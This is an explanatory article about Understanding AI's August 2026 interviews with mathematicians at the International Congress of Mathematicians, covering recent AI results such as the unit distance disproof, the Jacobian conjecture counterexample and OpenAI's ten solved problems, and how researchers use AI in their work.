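# Understanding AI's August 2026 interviews with 20 mathematicians about AI eclipsing them

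## Who was interviewed, by whom, and how?

Understanding AI published *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* in the first week of August 2026. The article is about how mathematicians view the rapid progress of artificial intelligence (AI) in their subject. Kai Williams, a reporter at the newsletter, went to Philadelphia in late July for the International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM), the most prestigious conference in mathematics. He spoke there with "over 20 mathematicians", from well-known professors to students about to begin graduate school, though the figure under the headline is 20.

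Many of the mathematicians were more optimistic than Williams had expected, at least about the near future and their own work. A fair number had found AI useful in their research, in limited ways, and seemed to expect it to keep complementing human talent. Others, especially the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman, thought AI might overtake people at everything mathematicians do. Even those who took that possibility seriously disliked the idea that AI would then have "solved" mathematics, because they saw answering open questions as only one of several reasons to do it. Williams himself thinks the field would keep its basic structure if AI stopped improving now, but that AI will probably keep improving.

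Kai Williams is the "I" of the reporting. Some people credit the article to Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who founded Understanding AI in 2023. The mistake is easy to make because Lee's signature appears near the top, but he signed only a note about the newsletter's first sponsored post. The best confirmation that Williams wrote the article is a comment on another newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. The commenter, whom that newsletter's author calls "Kai", linked to the article as a roundup he had just finished.

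Williams knows the subject better than most reporters would. In Understanding AI's *Welcome Kai!*, Lee told subscribers that Williams had a mathematics degree from Swarthmore College and a top-500 score in the Putnam, a notoriously hard competition for undergraduates. Williams then spent a year on programming at the Recurse Center and on AI safety at the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program (MATS), which trains people to research ways of keeping AI systems under control. He joined the newsletter on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Some of Tarbell's funders believe that AI threatens human survival, and the article's sponsor, 80,000 Hours, is a careers organisation that encourages people to work on that threat. Tarbell says its fellows keep full control of their reporting. The article shows little sign of a slant towards alarm. Williams was surprised to find optimism,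 and AI safety comes up only in connection with Tsimerman.

### The congress and the Fields Medal

The International Mathematical Union holds the ICM every four years. The 2026 congress ran from 23 to 30 July and offered hundreds of invited talks, panels and presentations, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). Over 3,000 mathematicians came, a spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*The ‘Olympics of Math’ is in Philly for the first time ever*, 2026). The United States had last hosted it in 1986.

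In May the Simons Foundation, the organisers' main partner, was already advertising AI as a theme of the congress in *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math’s Biggest Conference* (2026). *ICM 2026*, an eyewitness report by Freiberger and Thomas (2026) for the magazine Plus, describes the relationship between AI and mathematics as a strong thread through the week. Williams was therefore interviewing people where the subject was hard to avoid, which probably made them readier with an opinion than they would have been at work a few months earlier.

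At the opening ceremony the Union announces the winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics. It goes to between two and four mathematicians under 40 for their achievements and promise. The 2026 winners were Yu Deng, John Pardon, Jacob Tsimerman and Hong Wang, and each received 15,000 Canadian dollars with the medal, according to the Simons Foundation's *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to Four of World's Top Mathematicians* (2026).

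### Some terms

A proof is a chain of reasoning that leads from accepted starting points to a new statement by steps that a competent reader can check. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe or suspect to be true but have not proved. An open problem is any precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has answered, such as whether an unsettled conjecture is true.

Proving a conjecture about infinitely many cases takes an argument that covers them all. Refuting it takes one exception, a counterexample. In 1769 Leonhard Euler made a conjecture which implies that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers can never add up to another fifth power. It stood for almost two centuries. Then in 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published the result of a computer search:

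27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224, which disproves the conjecture. But checking the equation doesn't show why these numbers work, or whether there is any reason. Much of what the mathematicians told Williams depends on this difference between knowing that an answer is right and understanding it.

The AI systems are mostly large language models, programs that engineers train on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Engineers then train them further, for instance by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can mark. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. A model can write a proof in mathematical prose, but the proof may contain an error that takes an expert days to find. One remedy is Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model can write a proof in enough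 detail for a computer to check every step. The check shows whether the proof establishes the statement as typed into Lean, but people still have to judge whether that is the statement mathematicians had in mind.

### The people Williams spoke to

Eight of the 20 mathematicians appear by name. Tsimerman, a 38-year-old professor at the University of Toronto, gets the most space. He helped prove the André–Oort conjecture, a statement linking arithmetic and geometry that had been open since 1989. Williams interviewed him on 24 July, the day after he received his Fields Medal and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. His views on whether AI will eclipse mathematicians are not typical of the profession. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), a profile published on the day of the award, places him among the most prominent of those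 who think the field itself is in jeopardy.

Jeremy Avigad is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, where he directs the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) mentions his role as director. Williams draws on him mostly for how his colleagues use AI and how early-career mathematicians feel about it.

Two of the eight speak mainly as users of AI. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, has worked on how closely fractions can approximate other numbers. He relied on AI more heavily than anyone else Williams met. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez is a full-time professor at the University of Guadalajara in Mexico. His staff page there, CUCEI's *Alonso Castillo Ramírez*, lists cellular automata among his interests. These are grids of cells that each change state by a fixed rule that depends on their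 neighbours.

Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame appear briefly, as two people who pointed Williams to the same White House report. Both co-wrote the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which states the values its signatories want to protect as AI spreads. It was written by sixteen researchers from 15 universities, according to Leiden University (2026). Harris, a professor of mathematics at Columbia University, set out his reasons in June in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) and sat on a panel about the declaration at the congress. Ochigame is an assistant professor of cultural anthropology and development sociology, not a mathematician, and researches unorthodox models of computation, according to Leiden University's staff page *Rodrigo Ochigame*.

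The last two interviewees aren't working mathematicians either. Greg Burnham is a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the progress of AI, where he measures what the systems can do. David Bessis was a research mathematician who spent about a decade on geometric group theory before leaving in 2010 to found a machine learning company, as he told Quanta Magazine in *Mathematical Thinking Isn’t What You Think It Is*. He has since written a book about mathematical intuition. His 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy* describes his sadness over a way of life that he "walked away from" and that may soon disappear.

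Five of the eight do mathematics for a living or are training to, and one of those five was about to move to an AI company. Six of the eight (everyone except Neckrasov and Castillo-Ramirez) already had a professional or public stake in the question of AI and mathematics. That makes them well informed, but a poor guide to what an algebraist who has never written about AI thinks of it.

### The people Williams quotes

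Several of the article's most memorable passages come from public remarks or written work rather than interviews. Williams interviewed Tsimerman but also uses his answers at a press conference on 23 July. Yu Deng, of the University of Chicago, spoke at the same press conference. His prediction that AI will help mathematicians and not replace them is the article's clearest statement of the optimistic view, and Williams writes that he met many people who thought much the same. Deng was answering a high school reporter, who had asked the prizewinners what they would tell students anxious about their future in mathematics. Most people would try to give an encouraging answer to that question. The mathematicians who agreed with Deng in conversation were not under that pressure, but the article doesn't name most of them.

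Terence Tao, a 2006 Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a public lecture on mathematics in the age of AI on 24 July. Williams draws on it at length to discuss what mathematics is for.

The remaining four sources are written, and two predate current AI systems. Jordan Ellenberg's remarks on machines and mathematicians come from *How Not to Be Wrong*, a popular book published in 2014, years before the first chatbot that could attempt a proof. Williams cites a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982 and died in 2012. The essay is about how mathematicians understand one another, and it is Williams who applies it to AI. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, and Daniel Litt, who teaches at Toronto as Tsimerman does, wrote on their blogs with current systems in mind. Burnham had earlier interviewed Litt for a podcast. Fairly few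 mathematicians discuss AI in public, so the same names recur in the debate.

### How far the evidence reaches

Williams names eight of the people he interviewed, so if he spoke to more than 20, at least a dozen are anonymous. He reports that "many" were optimistic, "a fair number" had found AI helpful, and "several" thought it would be bad at inventing new theories, but he gives no counts. He also doesn't list his questions or explain how he chose whom to approach. These omissions are normal in a magazine feature, but they mean the article can't show, for example, that "most mathematicians expect AI to remain an assistant". It is good evidence that intelligent, well-placed people hold each of the views in it, but weak evidence of how common each view is.

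The missing names matter most for junior mathematicians. Williams met incoming graduate students, who have the most years of career at risk, but quotes none of them by name. The observation that younger mathematicians are more anxious may well be right, but it comes second-hand from Avigad, a senior professor.

In a comment on The Algorithmic Bridge, Williams writes that one surprise was that some mathematicians expect AI to climb "the rest of the ladder of abstraction fairly quickly". On this view, people can respond to automation by moving up to more abstract work, but only so many times. The article gives this opinion less emphasis and attributes it mainly to Tsimerman. Others evidently share it, though Williams does not say how many.

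A boycott probably made the crowd in Philadelphia more American than usual for an ICM. Any ICM already draws a large share of its participants from the host country, as the organisers noted beforehand in the Simons Foundation's *The ICM Comes to the United States, Philadelphia, July 23–30, 2026* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that more than 2,600 mathematicians signed a petition to stay away unless the congress left the United States, citing visa restrictions, immigration enforcement and the war in the Middle East. The French Mathematical Society, from one of the leading countries in mathematics, had said it would not take part, according to AMI Magazine's *Number of mathematicians boycotting US conference hits 2,300*. None of these objections had to do with AI, so there is no strong reason to think that the absentees would have answered Williams differently.

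Williams's interviews at the congress, which ran from 23 to 30 July, took place before OpenAI announced on Saturday 1 August that an unreleased model had solved ten open problems. The programmer Simon Willison noted the news on his blog the same day, in Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Williams's article dates from the days that followed, since he writes that the announcement came "on Saturday" and calls the congress "last month's conference". The people he talked to at the congress could already have known that an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture in May. They could also have known of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found with Claude, which Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, covered for Fortune on 21 July.

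The order is less certain for Burnham and Bessis because Williams does not say where or when he spoke to them. For the other interviewees, his remark that AI had helped mathematicians "in limited ways" describes their experience with the systems they could use before August 2026.

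## What had AI achieved in mathematics by then?

Understanding AI recalls that three years before the congress, the leading AI models struggled with arithmetic. Then in July 2025 several of them solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best high school students. The organisers already know the answers to Olympiad problems, so this didn't show that the models could do research, but Quanta Magazine reports that it led mathematicians who had dismissed them to try them. That October Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, spent about 12 hours over three days with ChatGPT, discarding its wrong proofs and feeding back the correct fragments, until he had settled a simplified version of a 1983 question about optimisation. He proved the full statement a few days later. Meanwhile, hobbyists began working through the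 problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has catalogued more than a thousand of these on a website. In January 2026 two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, solved one with GPT-5.2 Pro, as Quanta Magazine recounts in *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. By May, models had also answered over half of the research questions in a test called First Proof, and a Google DeepMind team had reported that its agent solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each.

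Few people had worked on most of those problems. The three results that Williams names in the article answered questions that many mathematicians knew about and some had worked on for years.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Nine points in a 3 by 3 grid with neighbours 1 apart form 12 such pairs, two in each row and two in each column. (Diagonal neighbours are √2 apart, so they don't count.) Nine points form more pairs when they make three copies of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, all facing the same way, with one copy at each corner of another triangle of the same size that is tilted a little relative to them. Each point is then 1 away from the two other points in its own copy and from one point in each of the other two copies, so there are 9 × 4 ÷ 2 = 18 pairs.

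Erdős wanted to know how the maximum grows as n does. A row of n points gives n − 1 pairs and a large square grid gives about 2n, so both counts grow in proportion to n. He found a way to do slightly better, with about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for a fixed number c. The extra part of the exponent, c/log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for any quantity that tends to zero as n grows. If he was right, every sufficiently large set of n points has fewer than n^1.001 pairs, and the same holds for any other fixed exponent above 1.

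Mathematicians could prove only much weaker limits. Two different circles of radius 1 cross at most twice, and from this Erdős deduced that the number of pairs is at most about n^(3/2). Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered that limit to about n^(4/3) in 1984, and it has hardly improved since. For a million points, ignoring constant factors, these limits are a billion and a hundred million, while a plain grid has about two million pairs. Most experts thought the true maximum was near the low end of that range.

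Erdős's way of beating the plain grid helps explain what OpenAI's model did. If two grid points are a apart horizontally and b apart vertically, the distance between them is √(a² + b²). The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Counting both orders and all the signs, there are 16 different steps of length √65 from one grid point to another. In a big enough grid, nearly every point therefore has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes those distances 1, which gives about 8n pairs instead of 2n. Replacing 65 with 65 × 17 = 1,105 raises the number of steps to 32, and each further prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 doubles it again. But the steps also get longer, so the grid has to get bigger to hold them, and Erdős's bound is the best that this trade-off allows.

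Algebraic number theory explains the doubling. The points of a grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. 5 is not prime among these numbers, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Likewise, 13 equals (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a step of length √65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) is 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) is 8 − i. Each prime has two factors to choose from, so it doubles the number of steps.

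The Gaussian integers belong to a number field, a system that extends the ordinary fractions with solutions of polynomial equations. This field has degree 2 because two ordinary numbers specify a + bi. Other fields have much higher degrees, and in a field of degree D a single prime can split into up to D factors. Those form D/2 pairs, so one prime can give 2^(D/2) choices. As Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on his blog What's new, Erdős keeps the degree fixed and increases the number of primes, while OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and increased the degree.

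Numbers in a high-degree field usually factor in more than one way, which rules out some of the choices, and the field's elements can be so thinly spread that the extra steps don't help. The model solved both problems with Golod–Shafarevich towers, which number theorists have known since the 1960s. These are infinite sequences of ever larger fields whose elements don't become too thinly spread. A number in a field of degree D can be treated as a point in D-dimensional space. The construction takes a large block of these points and projects it onto the plane so that all the chosen steps have length exactly 1.

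OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that, for some fixed δ greater than zero, there are infinitely many n for which some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs. Any such δ, however small, refutes the conjecture.

The model's proof gave no value for δ. Nine mathematicians wrote a shorter version, from which Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) extracted a value of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Sawin (2026), one of the nine, soon raised it to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* by tightening every step. By early July it had reached about 0.036, according to What's new. These improvements are substantial only for sets too large to draw, since n^0.014 doesn't reach 10 until n is around 10⁷¹.

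People contributed very little to the discovery itself. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems and had not trained it for this one or for mathematics in particular. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof before outside experts did. Alon and colleagues explain that the model generated the mathematics in one go, and that people then worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the writing. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that OpenAI is the paper's only author.

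People contributed much more before and after the proof. The towers and a counting trick that the proof relies on were already in the literature, and Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, objected that the model's paper did not properly credit closely related work. Afterwards, Will Sawin saw that a single prime was enough, and Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower. Bloom, Sawin and two others then used a related technique to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

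According to Bloom, nobody had found the construction in 80 years because one person would have had to work seriously on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think it worth moving to other number fields, and know enough about towers of them. Sawin adds that in any one fixed field, Erdős's method gives the same bound as it does with the Gaussian integers, so someone who tried a few fields would see no sign that larger ones help.

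Wood believes that if someone had asked the nine of them to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. That is hard to test. Jacob Tsimerman, also one of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample of roughly this kind. He had even thought of letting the degree grow, but found the prospect "very scary", because such arguments are hard to keep track of and often fail. His experience suggests that a team might have found a counterexample, but also that persistence mattered a good deal, and the model was more persistent than he was.

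### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes in some numbers and gives back the same number of outputs, each computed with only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) sends (3, 2) to (7, 2). Subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes this. The map that does so sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), which takes (7, 2) back to (3, 2) and returns every other point to where it started. The original map therefore has an inverse that is also a polynomial map.

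The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squashes space near each point. For two variables, it is calculated from a square of four rates, which give how fast each output changes as each input changes. Here the first output changes at rate 1 with x and 2y with y, and the second at rate 0 with x and 1 with y, so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 for every x and y. When a determinant isn't zero at a point, the map doesn't crush space there, and one can reverse it within a small enough neighbourhood.

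Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. This means that a polynomial map that is reversible near every point should be reversible as a whole. The exponential function e^z on the complex numbers, which isn't a polynomial, is reversible near every point but not as a whole, because it sends both 0 and 2πi to 1. Mathematicians hoped that polynomials were too rigid for this to happen. The conjecture attracted many false proofs, including one each by the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, according to *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* in Monash Lens. Stephen Smale included the conjecture in his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

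On 19 July 2026, during the football World Cup final, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on X that the conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It sends three numbers (x, y, z) to three others:

first output: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

second output: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third output: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which a tedious but routine calculation confirms. Yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send that one point back to all three, which no function can do, so the map has no inverse, polynomial or otherwise.

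A school student could check the arithmetic. At the second point xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first output is then −1/8 × 13/2 + 9/4 × 1/4, or −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4. The other two outputs come to zero in the same way. The third point needs no separate calculation, because reversing the signs of x and y leaves the first output unchanged and flips the signs of the other two, which are zero. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg that mathematicians had checked the result in Lean by the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) provided an independent check on 20 July in Isabelle, another proof-checking system.

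Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that although people could see the answer was right, "it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Tao published one on 21 July, the day that interview appeared. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) he starts from the multiplication of polynomials. The cubic t³ − 6t² + 11t − 6 is zero at 1, 2 and 3, and it is the product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways:

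(t − 1)(t² − 5t + 6) = (t − 2)(t² − 4t + 3) = (t − 3)(t² − 3t + 2)

Knowing the cubic therefore doesn't tell you which pair it came from. But if you start with the first pair, say, and change its numbers very slightly, the root of the linear factor stays close to 1, so you can still tell it apart from the roots near 2 and 3. So once the scale of the factors is fixed, multiplication is reversible near each pair but not overall, which is the behaviour the conjecture rules out. The last step is to fit this into three dimensions. Tao shows that the pairs whose product satisfies a certain condition form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and he gives the formulas for converting between the two. He admits he has no fully satisfying explanation of why this step works.

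The counterexample disproves the conjecture in every dimension from three upwards. Cook (2026) points out in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that the map can be extended to more variables by applying it to three of them and leaving the rest unchanged. In one dimension the conjecture is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line. In two dimensions it was still open in November, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026), and computations had confirmed it for polynomials up to degree 100. The counterexample therefore does not refute the version Ludwig Kraus stated in 1884, which concerned only two variables.

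How much Alpöge contributed is unclear. Mathew supplied the question, and Alpöge is a specialist who has used algorithms in his research for years. Monash Lens noted that week that Alpöge had not yet made public how he prompted Fable or what it produced. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reported that the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that the result took more than a one-line prompt. But it also reported that the OpenAI researcher Aaron Lou said an internal version of Codex found essentially the same counterexample on its own. If so, the human contribution may have been small.

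Mathematicians also disagreed about how impressive the search was. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University thought it was to be expected, because there are a great many polynomials and machines can get through more of them than people can. Tao thought that brute force was very unlikely to have worked. By his count, the determinant of a degree-seven map in three variables can have over 1,300 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must cancel, while the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. This is a good argument against blind trial and error, but it doesn't rule out a search that some structural idea had already narrowed.

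Others extended the result quickly, often with AI. Within a day, the software developer Alexis Gallagher used GPT-5.6 to turn the single map into an infinite family. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) built maps in each of those dimensions that send as many typical points as one likes to the same place. Gao used Fable to help with the proofs and the writing. In September, van den Essen (2026), who had written a book on the subject in 2000, showed in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* how one could have found such a map by elementary means.

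### The ten results of 1 August

The unit distance and Jacobian results were both counterexamples. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who studied the unit distance result, at first misheard and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be over for mathematicians. The next day he was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could more easily imagine a machine getting lucky with a construction than finding a major new proof. But on 10 July, according to Alberto, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, the public model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old statement about networks. OpenAI's later list includes several proofs that cover infinitely many cases.

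An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, produced all ten. The problems had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade, according to OpenAI's August announcement. They were:

- Sphere packing: lower ceilings on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space.
- Codes: exponentially lower ceilings on how many strings of 0s and 1s a code can contain if any two must differ in a given number of places, with similar results for points on a sphere.
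- Non-sofic groups: a proof that they exist.
- Connes's rigidity conjecture: a disproof of the idea that certain groups can be recovered from the algebras of operators built from them.
- Arithmetic circuits: higher minimum numbers of steps for computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant.
- Quantum parallel repetition: a proof that in general two-player quantum games that players can't win with certainty, the chance of winning many copies at once falls exponentially.
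- The closest vector problem: a proof that finding even a rough approximation to the nearest point of a high-dimensional grid is hard.
- Ehrhart's volume conjecture: the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it.
- Multicolour Ramsey numbers: a faster-than-exponential lower bound on how large a network must be before colouring its links forces a triangle of one colour.
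- Extremal numbers: answers to two Erdős problems about how many links a network can have while avoiding given patterns.

Sphere packing is the easiest to picture. In three dimensions, the densest way to arrange equal balls is the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Mathematicians know the exact maximum density in only a handful of dimensions, and in high dimensions they are far from knowing it. A simple argument gives a lower bound. If a packing has no room for another sphere, doubling every radius must cover all of space. In n dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 2ⁿ, so the original spheres filled at least 1/2ⁿ of space. An upper bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every possible arrangement. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published a method that turns a suitable function into an upper bound, and the model lowered the bound in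 high dimensions to what OpenAI calls the Cohn–Elkies threshold. This narrows the range in which the maximum density can lie, but doesn't determine the best packing.

The result on non-sofic groups answers the question of whether every group is sofic. A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be carried out one after another, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. Shuffles of finitely many objects can represent any finite group exactly, but the most they can do for an infinite group is approximate it. For example, adding whole numbers is an infinite group. To imitate adding numbers up to 100, one can arrange a thousand objects in a circle and let "add k" mean "move every object k places round". A group is sofic if, for any finite selection of its operations and any margin of error, some shuffles of a finite set combine in nearly the same way and still keep different operations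 apart. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and many familiar groups turned out to be sofic, but nobody knew whether all groups were. The model constructed the first one that is not, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

This too is a kind of counterexample, but nobody could check it with a calculator, because it takes a long proof to show that every attempt at imitation fails, however many objects are shuffled. OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript with all ten arguments and a Lean version of each. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the word programmers write in place of an unproved step.

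According to OpenAI, the model found the mathematical arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated the proofs into Lean. The company takes responsibility for their correctness but says that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the results came about. People also chose the problems, which matters because all ten were precise questions that mathematicians had already formulated and recognised as worth answering.

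The price drew the most attention. OpenAI estimated that the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, at the rates it charged for its public model Sol. Willison took this to mean $2,000 for each problem, but the announcement gives it as the total. Even on his reading, the ten would have cost $20,000, less than a year of a graduate student's time. The estimate leaves out the cost of developing the model and the work of the people who wrote up the results. It also covers only the successes, and Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it spent money on without solving them. Alberto reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said after the announcement that they had tried other major problems and failed.

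## How capable did they find AI in their own work?

According to Understanding AI, the mathematicians Williams met most commonly used AI to learn about techniques from parts of the literature they didn't know. For example, when Vasiliy Neckrasov, the Brandeis graduate student, needed tools from an unfamiliar area, he used to have to read "a giant textbook for 500 pages" without knowing whether it would help with his problem. Now he uses AI to quickly find the right material. He still reads it himself, and says he is more motivated because he knows he needs exactly those results.

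Jeremy Avigad told Williams that a lot of his colleagues use AI like this, and that people feel less threatened by a powerful search engine than by a system that proves theorems itself. This makes sense, because mathematicians build their careers on what they prove. But the two uses overlap. Much research consists of noticing that a known method, with some changes, settles a new question, so a system that finds the method has already done part of the proof.

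### Castillo-Ramirez's cellular automaton

Some mathematicians had used AI to solve problems directly, though only as part of larger projects. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez said ChatGPT had constructed a cellular automaton with special properties he needed. He was impressed because the automaton would have been "very difficult to find" even with a computer program.

John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam invented cellular automata in the 1940s as models of self-replication. *Functorial Analysis of Group-Alphabet Cellular Automata* (2026) gives Rule 90 as the simplest example. Each cell in a row holds a 0 or a 1, and at every step it becomes the sum of its two neighbours, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. If seven cells form a ring, so that the first and last are neighbours, a single 1 spreads like this:

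0 0 0 1 0 0 0

0 0 1 0 1 0 0

0 1 0 0 0 1 0

1 0 1 0 1 0 1

Under this rule, each 1 contributes to two cells in the next row, so every new row on the ring has an even number of 1s. The top row has only one 1, so no earlier row could have produced it. We also can't run the rule backwards with certainty, because swapping all the 0s and 1s in a row leaves the next row unchanged.

Finding an automaton with a particular combination of properties is hard because there are so many rules. If each cell's next value depends on three cells, there are 256 possible rules. With five cells there are over four billion, and with seven about 3 × 10³⁸, far too many for a program to try one by one.

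Williams doesn't say which automaton ChatGPT found or which project it belonged to, so it is hard to match to a paper. The most likely candidates are papers about "lazy" automata, which change a cell only where one chosen pattern appears. In *When do lazy and invertible cellular automata generate all cellular automata?*, Alcalá-Arroyo and Castillo-Ramirez (2026) show that, on an infinite row, running lazy and reversible automata in succession can't produce every automaton. They prove that a lazy automaton always leaves some rows out of reach, and so does anything built with one. Rule 90 can reach every row, so it can't be built with a lazy automaton. It also can't be built from reversible automata alone, because they produce only reversible automata and Rule 90 isn't reversible.

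The smallest finite exception has four cells in a two-by-two square that wraps round at the edges. *Generation by lazy and invertible cellular automata over the Klein four-group* (Alcalá-Arroyo, Castillo-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) shows that 59,712 of its 65,536 automata can be built in this way and 5,824 can't. One of the 5,824 swaps the 0s and 1s in any square with three 1s and leaves every other square unchanged. Castillo-Ramirez described this kind of example, but he probably meant a different one, because an ordinary program can go through 65,536 automata.

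Both papers date from October 2026, as does another from his group, *Idempotence criteria for lazy cellular automata*. It states that its authors used ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 for "mathematical exploration and discovery" and wrote and verified all the arguments themselves. OpenAI released Astra after Williams was in Philadelphia, so this work came later, but the division of labour is much the same.

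### Neckrasov's heavier use

Neckrasov, the heaviest user Williams met, pays $200 a month to use Codex for searching the literature, filling gaps in proofs and reviewing drafts of his papers. Before he asks it to prove anything, he has a picture of the project and its methods. He tells the AI which papers to read and which approach to follow, and lets it fill in the details. He wants it to speed up his own ideas "rather than replace" them.

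This partly describes what Codex can do and partly reflects a choice about what to let it do. Someone who fixes the method in advance learns whether the AI can carry it out, but not whether it would have found a better one. Neckrasov, Avigad and Castillo-Ramirez also describe only uses that worked, and the article doesn't say how often AI failed them.

### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, measures AI's failures as well as its successes. Its organisers collect research problems that people have solved but not published, so that AI systems can't look up the answers. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) shared ten questions from their own work in *First Proof* and gave anyone a week to try them. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the best public models had proved two of the ten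 in the team's own tests. Outsiders who combined several models proved one more. OpenAI appeared to have solved five and Google DeepMind six, covering about eight different questions between them.

Nobody had checked how much help those systems got. OpenAI acknowledged in its *First Proof submissions* that for some problems, people had picked the best of a few attempts. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes the company as saying that it sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful.

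Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch* that the organisers therefore ran every test themselves for the June round. They chose ten problems from many fields, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors had first tried the problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes, and the models had solved none of them. This made the test harder than a random sample of research questions with similarly short proofs would have been.

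Four AI systems then had 24 hours to work on the problems without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to break up a problem and check the work. Two or three experts from a group of 30 graded each answer without knowing which system had produced it. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

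Seven of the ten problems received a pass for at least one system. Scientific American called this a C– in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. According to the organisers' later comparison, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five by itself and a harness called ProofCouncil solved seven.

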